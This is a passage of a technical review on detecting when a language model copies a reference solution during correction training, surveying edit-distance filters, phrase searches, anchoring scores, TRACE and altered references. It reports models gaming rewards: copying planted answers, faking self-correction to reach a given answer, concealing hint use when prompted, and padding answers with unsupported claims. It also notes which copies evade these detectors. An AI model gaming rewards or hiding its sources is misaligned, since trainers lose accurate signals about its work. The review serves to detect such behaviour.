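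The instructions for mathematics were to insert the error in one to four places, update later calculations to match, and preserve most of the original wording. Even an early error therefore takes only a small edit to undo. A cut-off calibrated on these repairs would probably be too low for natural errors, like the false claim about repeating sequences, where the policy has to write a new argument from the error onward.

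In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models recover from planted errors. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, Llama 3.1 405B inserted one small error, and the model continued as if the text were its own. In another version, every model continued from the same openings, written by Llama 3.1 405B. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for four of the seven models, all now old.

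| Model | No planted error | Error in its own opening | Error in Llama's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 46.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 24.0% |
| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 87.0% |

QwQ recovered far more often when it had written the opening itself. Silver and colleagues suggest that whether it checks its work depends on the style of the text it is continuing. It is therefore better to plant errors in the policy's own drafts, because another model's drafts could lead to very different repairs.

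Silver and colleagues warn that the errors they used may have been easier to fix than natural ones, because another model had inserted them and they were small slips that didn't change the overall approach. Many contradicted the problem. In one case, the altered text gave a building six units per floor when the problem said eight, so a model could find the error by rereading the problem. The researchers suggest that it would be more realistic to choose wrong continuations that the tested model considers likely.

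Some of the recoveries also left the error in place. One problem asks for the combined weight of two people who weigh 125 and 498 pounds. The planted error changed the plus sign to a minus sign, and Gemma 2 27B continued with the correct total, so the text reads 125 − 498 = 623. This mismatch between working and answer would suggest a patched copy, but the model had no reference to copy from. It may have remembered the answer or ignored the sign. A trainer who counts every correct answer in such a test as a repair will include some revisions that didn't fix the error.

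### Published cut-offs and their purposes

The closest published precedent for a cut-off on corrections comes from Lin and Han (2026), in *Surgical Post-Training*. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B with small edits, and Lin and Han trained the Qwen model on the results. They discarded any correction with a change ratio above 0.6, where

$$\text{change ratio} = 1 - \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the corrected solution}}$$

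Training used about 4,000 pairs of wrong and corrected solutions. Lin and Han set the cut-off at 0.6 to keep as many pairs as possible without lowering the trained model's scores. They tested the cut-off for that purpose, but not on labelled copies. The policy in their setup never wrote the corrections.

Their ratio could also miss copies because deletions don't raise it. It divides by the length of the corrected solution, so a correction that keeps only ten tokens of a 40-token draft and adds nothing has a ratio of 0. If a policy replaced a draft of several thousand tokens with a short reference, many of the reference's common words and symbols would appear somewhere in the draft in the same order. The ratio could then fall below 0.6 even though the policy had copied the whole reference.

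Several other cut-offs reject texts that have changed too much, but for reasons unrelated to copying. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model responds to style instead of substance. It rewrites the style of a good response and uses token overlap to check that the content is preserved. For mathematics and code, it also requires the rewrite to keep every number, a rule that would reject most repairs of an arithmetic error. *RLDE* (Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2026) penalises a document editor for losing meaning or length, because the editor could otherwise improve readability scores by deleting text.

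*Minerva* (2026), which trains models to analyse cyber threats, filters out reasoning that has almost no words in common with the task and its reference labels, so a copy of the reference would easily pass. *RM-Distiller* (2026) has a teacher model improve weak responses. Its edit-distance cut-off discards only the responses the teacher left unchanged, and a separate rule discards those whose quality score rose too little.

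| Source | Cut-off | What it rejects or penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Han | Change ratio of 0.6 | Larger changes | Keep corrections close to the model's own writing |
| Liu and colleagues | Token overlap of 0.55, or 0.85 for mathematics and 0.75 for code | Less overlap | Preserve content when style changes |
| Parkar and colleagues | Similarity in meaning of 0.85 and length ratio of 0.80 | Lower values | Prevent mass deletion |
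| *Minerva* | Word overlap of 0.05 | Less overlap | Keep reasoning tied to the task |
| *RM-Distiller* | Edit distance of 0 | Unchanged responses | Ensure that the teacher improved something |

Liu and colleagues varied other settings, but not the overlap values. When Parkar and colleagues removed the penalty for lost meaning, the editor cut documents to 55% of their original length, compared with 97% when the penalty was applied. That is good evidence for having a penalty, but it doesn't show that 0.85 is the right threshold.

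Zhong and colleagues' 50% limit on overlap with a developer's code is closer to what a trainer needs here, because they used it to exclude code that a model might have remembered. They did not report how many independently written programs it also excluded.

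## Checking directly whether the reference was used

Even a well-chosen cut-off on edit size can't show where the new text came from. To find out, a trainer can look for signs of the reference in what the policy writes, or change the reference and see whether the revision changes with it. A trainer can also limit how much of the reference the policy sees.

### Searching for telltale phrases

Solutions written with a reference in the prompt sometimes mention it. *Steer, Don't Tell* counts exact matches, ignoring capitalization, to twelve phrases such as "the hint says", "reference solution" and "user gave the answer". Solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote with the reference in its prompt averaged 26 matches each. Solutions from the paper's own method, which limits how far a hint can steer the model, averaged 0.015.

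The researchers acknowledge that a solution with no matches may still depend on the reference, and also had GPT-5.6 check their own method's output. The list can miss a solution that mentions the reference in different words. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) gave a model the correct labels for security alerts it had misclassified and asked it to explain them. The model often wrote something like "the answer is provided, and thus the correct answer is malicious", which contains none of the twelve phrases. The list can also raise false alarms, since "given answer" would match a harmless mention of "the given answer choices".

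A phrase search is even weaker if the prompt tells the model to hide its source. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the answers to questions that were too hard for it, told it never to mention the hint, and discarded any response containing the word "hint". For a question about the perimeter of a triangle inside an ellipse, the prompt gives the answer, 20, and tells the model to pretend not to have seen it.

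The prompt even suggests writing "this does not feel right... maybe I should try again" instead, and then reasoning towards the supplied answer. The result reads like self-correction, so a trainer who used this method for revisions would discard the clumsy copies and keep the ones that look most like genuine corrections.

Telling a model to conceal a hint doesn't always work. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, the prompt included an instruction not to discuss the hint, but the model's unrestricted solutions still averaged 25 matches. A phrase search is worth running because it takes almost no effort, but a low count is reassuring only if nothing in the prompt or the reward encouraged concealment.

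A language model can look for subtler signs that the reference was used. Khanna and colleagues used one to keep only explanations that read as independent analysis, but this selects for explanations that seem independent, whether or not they are. Training a policy against such a judge is also risky. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, rewarded a policy when a language model judged its answer correct. In long runs, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the solutions became full of unsupported claims that the answer was right. Averaging the verdicts of four models did not prevent this.

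### Measuring dependence on the reference

*Steer, Don't Tell* also measures how much a solution helps a model predict the reference. Write x for the problem, y for the solution, s for the reference, and ℓ for the average log-probability per token that the model gives the reference. The measure, called probabilistic anchoring, is

$$\frac{\ell(s \mid x, y) - \ell(s \mid x)}{-\,\ell(s \mid x)}$$

with negative values set to 0. If ℓ is −1.0 given only the problem and −0.9 given the solution as well, the score is 10%. This could reveal a paraphrased copy that edit distance to the reference would miss. As with that distance, a trainer would need to compare scores with those of independent solutions.

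A second measure, lexical anchoring, is based on whether the text of the correct answer appears in the solution, and it mostly tracks whether the solution is right. Restricting the hint's influence lowered lexical anchoring from 76% to 42% across all solutions. On problems that the model solved both with and without the restriction, lexical anchoring was almost equal, at 84% and 85%. Average probabilistic anchoring on those problems was still lower with the restriction, at 5.6% compared with 8.4% without it.

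### How early the answer appears

A model given the answer in advance tends to state it early. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, while the other also gave the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They took 935 problems with a correct solution under both prompts and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set of solutions.

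Their answer-first rate is the share of solutions that state the final answer within the first 20% of the reasoning. It was 47.4% when the prompt gave the answer and 26.6% when it did not. After training on the solutions written without the answer, the model scored 95.1% on MATH-500, about the same as the original model's 95.2%. After training on the solutions written with the answer, it scored 78.9%, although every training solution was correct.

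Most of the harm came from asking the model to reason towards the answer. When the prompt gave the answer but told the model to derive it and state it only at the end, the trained model scored 90.7%. With two instructions that were more neutral, it scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

Lee and colleagues then took the solutions written with the answer in view, split them at the 20% mark, and trained on each part separately. As a control, they trained on solutions to the same problems that were written without the answer in view. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy from one training run.

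| Problems | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 438 where the answer-shown solution states the answer early | 64.2% | 94.0% |
| 497 where it states the answer later or not at all | 86.2% | 94.8% |

Discarding the early group would remove most of the harm, but the remaining solutions still lower the score by 8.6 points. Deleting only the line that first states the answer in each of the 438 solutions raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%, which is also not a full recovery.

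The measure is too weak to identify individual copies. If 100 of 1,000 solutions came from a model that had seen the answer, a filter with these rates would flag about 47 of those 100 and 239 of the other 900, for a precision of 17%. Its false-alarm rate also varies by problem. In the first row of the table, 48.9% of the solutions written without the answer stated it early, compared with 6.0% in the second row. The filter would also miss a patched copy that changes only the last line of a draft.

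For programs, a search for text copied from the reference worked better. The reasoning contained a verbatim fragment of the reference program in 92.1% of solutions when the model had seen it and in 12.2% when it had not. If the model had again seen the reference for 100 of 1,000 solutions, precision would be 46%.

### Forcing an early answer

A model can also write a plausible derivation that it did not need to reach its answer. To detect this, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) introduce TRACE in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* They cut a model's reasoning short at several points, make it answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. They then plot this reward against the share of the reasoning kept and take the area under the curve.

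Suppose a model's reasoning is cut off after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that reads the answer from its prompt might earn 1 at every cut, which gives it a score of 1. A model that works the answer out might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, which gives it a score of about 0.33. TRACE flags a response if its score is above the policy's average score before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to exploit planted answers. In mathematics, the correct answer appeared before the question and looked like a problem number. In programming, the prompt contained a complete correct solution, an instruction not to use it, and a request to admit any use of it. The models learned to copy in both cases. The programming experiment resembles correction training with a visible reference, except that there was no draft to correct.

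One of the mathematics responses is effectively a patched copy. In the problem, a horse on a chessboard earns two carrots each time it lands on a black square and gives up one for every move. The planted answer was 0. The model reached a net gain of 2 carrots in its reasoning, then asserted without support that the horse would always give up more than it earned, and answered 0. Wang and colleagues report that the model "corrected" itself like this when its own result conflicted with the planted answer, but not when they removed that answer. Edit distance would miss such a small change, but forcing the model to answer early can reveal it.

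For a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics and 0.6 in programming. A much larger language model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7 in mathematics and stayed below 0.1 in programming, where the copied solutions came with convincing explanations.

The method is harder to use when the prompt openly labels the reference. A policy that would normally repair its draft may copy the reference's answer when forced to respond at once. Wang and colleagues say they did not fully study policies that can exploit a hint before training. A nearly correct draft causes a similar problem, because a capable model could finish the remainder problem immediately from 192.

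A trainer could instead remove the reference, delete the revision's final answer and ask the model to complete the revision. The model should still answer 3 if the revision is a repair that reaches 24, but it would probably answer 1 if the revision is a patched copy that still gives the remainder of 192 as 1. This variation seems to be untested, and it would not catch a full copy, because the working in a full copy is valid.

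TRACE also gives high scores to models that keep writing after they have found the answer. Wang and colleagues suggest correcting for this with problems that contain no planted answer. They expect that penalising high scores during training would teach a policy to hide its copying, so TRACE is better suited to monitoring than to use in the reward.

### Changing the reference

The most direct test is to alter the reference and see whether the revision changes to match. In the remainder problem, a trainer could change the reference's last line to "−4 leaves remainder 5" and have the policy revise the same draft. If the revision now gives 5 as the answer, the policy is copying the reference.

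Researchers have used this kind of test, though apparently not on revisions in correction training. Wang and colleagues label a response as a hack if the model succeeds with the correct hint but fails with a wrong one, which they consider stricter than removing the hint. In one programming task, the model had to find the next larger number with the same digits. When given the wrong hint, the model still described that task in its reasoning, but it wrote a program that checked whether a number describes its own digits.

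*Would this change your answer?* (2026) instead samples a model's answers with and without a cue, such as a claim that a professor favours option B, and checks whether the cue changes the answer. In correction training, removing the reference would show whether the policy benefits from it, but not whether the policy copies the reference or uses it as a hint.

A wrong reference can make a policy fail by confusing it, even if the policy doesn't copy, so it is safer to count only the revisions that repeat the planted error. Suppose a policy repeats the error in 120 of 200 tests, and gives the same wrong answers in 4 of 200 without a reference. The difference suggests that it copies the answer in about 58% of cases. A trainer could use this estimate to decide whether an edit-distance filter is worthwhile.

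The test might miss a policy that checks the reference before copying, since the policy could reject the altered version and still copy a correct one. The planted error should therefore be hard to notice. The test also requires a reference in the prompt, so it can't detect copying from memory. Researchers have to examine the revisions themselves, because gains after training can mislead, as Shrestha and Tessier's experiment with mismatched references showed.

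Altered references would be less useful for training a policy not to copy. Suppose the trainer alters a share f of the references and rewards only answers that are really correct. With the success rates assumed earlier, the expected reward is 0.98(1 − f) for copying and 0.30 for attempting a repair. Copying has the lower expected reward only if f is above 69%, when most of the references would be wrong.

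### Removing the answer from the reference

Trainers can make copying harder by removing the final answer from the reference. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave small models hints on difficult benchmarks to predict how larger models would perform without hints. A language model rewrote each correct solution to stop just before the final step, so that the tested models could not simply copy the answer.

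They then searched the 2,360 rewritten solutions for the answers and found 177 matches, but only six solutions stated the answer. In the others, the same characters appeared for another reason, for example as a quantity in the problem or part of a larger number. Discarding every match would lose 171 usable references to remove six bad ones, and a plain text search could still miss an answer written in another form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2.

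Shortening the reference, like *InT*'s rule against stating the final answer, still leaves the method visible. In the remainder problem, the shortened reference would stop at −4, and the policy would only have to add 7.

A hint about the model's own mistake can be more useful than a reference with the answer removed. *Steer, Don't Tell* compared the two on 197 problems, with 16 attempts at each. The model produced 56 correct solutions across 27 problems when given reference solutions without their answers, and 166 across 60 when given diagnoses of its failed attempts. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, cites a similar result, in which students scored 5.27 points higher when the teacher had a critique matched to the steps of their solution than when it had the reference. According to the review, a model that sees the reference changes its behaviour at every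 token, including those that were already correct.

*What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) also removes the explicit solution steps from what the teacher sees, and compares three levels of abstraction.

### Keeping the reference from the model that writes

Lee and colleagues recommend generating solutions without showing the model an answer. This rules out copying from the prompt, but it provides no training examples for problems that the model never solves. Qwen3-8B failed all 64 attempts at each of the 197 problems in *Steer, Don't Tell*, and doubling the attempts to 128 solved only one of them.

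With the full reference in its prompt, the model produced correct solutions to all 197. The paper's own method solved 147. It gives the model a diagnosis of its error but allows only tokens that would have a probability above 2% without the diagnosis. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems after the researchers fine-tuned models on these solutions and resumed reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run.

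| Extra training solutions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 61.9% | 52.2% |
| Written with the full reference | 62.0% | 47.7% |
| Written with restricted hints | 66.8% | 57.4% |

Solutions that a model wrote with the reference in view covered all 197 problems, but training on them barely helped the larger model and harmed the smaller one. Lee and colleagues found similar harm when they showed the model the answer only for problems it had failed. Adding those solutions to the training data lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%. The model had little room to improve on that test, so the result doesn't rule out benefits on harder problems.

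In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues, 2026), a second model, the tutor, reads the reference. It checks the writer's progress, cuts a failed attempt back to its last useful paragraph and inserts a hint. The weakest hint names the next goal, and the strongest carries out the step the writer is stuck on. Hints get stronger when the writer stalls and weaker when it makes progress.

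The writer solved 768 of 2,500 competition problems unaided and another 1,362 with hints. After the researchers removed faulty solutions, a 4-billion-parameter student trained on the remaining solutions of both kinds scored 64.4% on recent AIME competitions. A student trained only on the unaided solutions scored 59.9%, but it also had fewer examples. In 238 of the accepted solutions, the hints reached full strength without verified progress, so the tutor supplied more of the reasoning than intended. The tutor also rewrites its hints in the writer's style, so a phrase search probably wouldn't find them.

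For correction training, this evidence favours having a tutor read the reference and give the policy only a short hint about its error. Trainers would lose some correct revisions and have to run the tutor, but they could still use problems that the policy cannot solve alone.

### Checks that complement an edit-distance filter

If the full reference has to stay in the prompt, comparing revisions with the reference and occasionally altering it would address different weaknesses of an edit-distance filter. The table shows the expected results for a draft that differs greatly from the reference but needs only a small correction.

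| Revision | Far from the draft | Close to the reference | Repeats an error planted in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | No | No | No |
| Patched copy | No | No | Yes |
| Fresh solution | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Paraphrased copy | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Full copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Measuring the distance to the reference takes little enough compute to do for every large edit, and it would keep the filter from rejecting many fresh solutions. A search for copied fragments can run at the same time. Detecting patched and paraphrased copies requires generating new revisions with an altered reference, so a trainer would probably test only a sample. That sample should include small edits, because the edit-distance filter accepts them without further checks.
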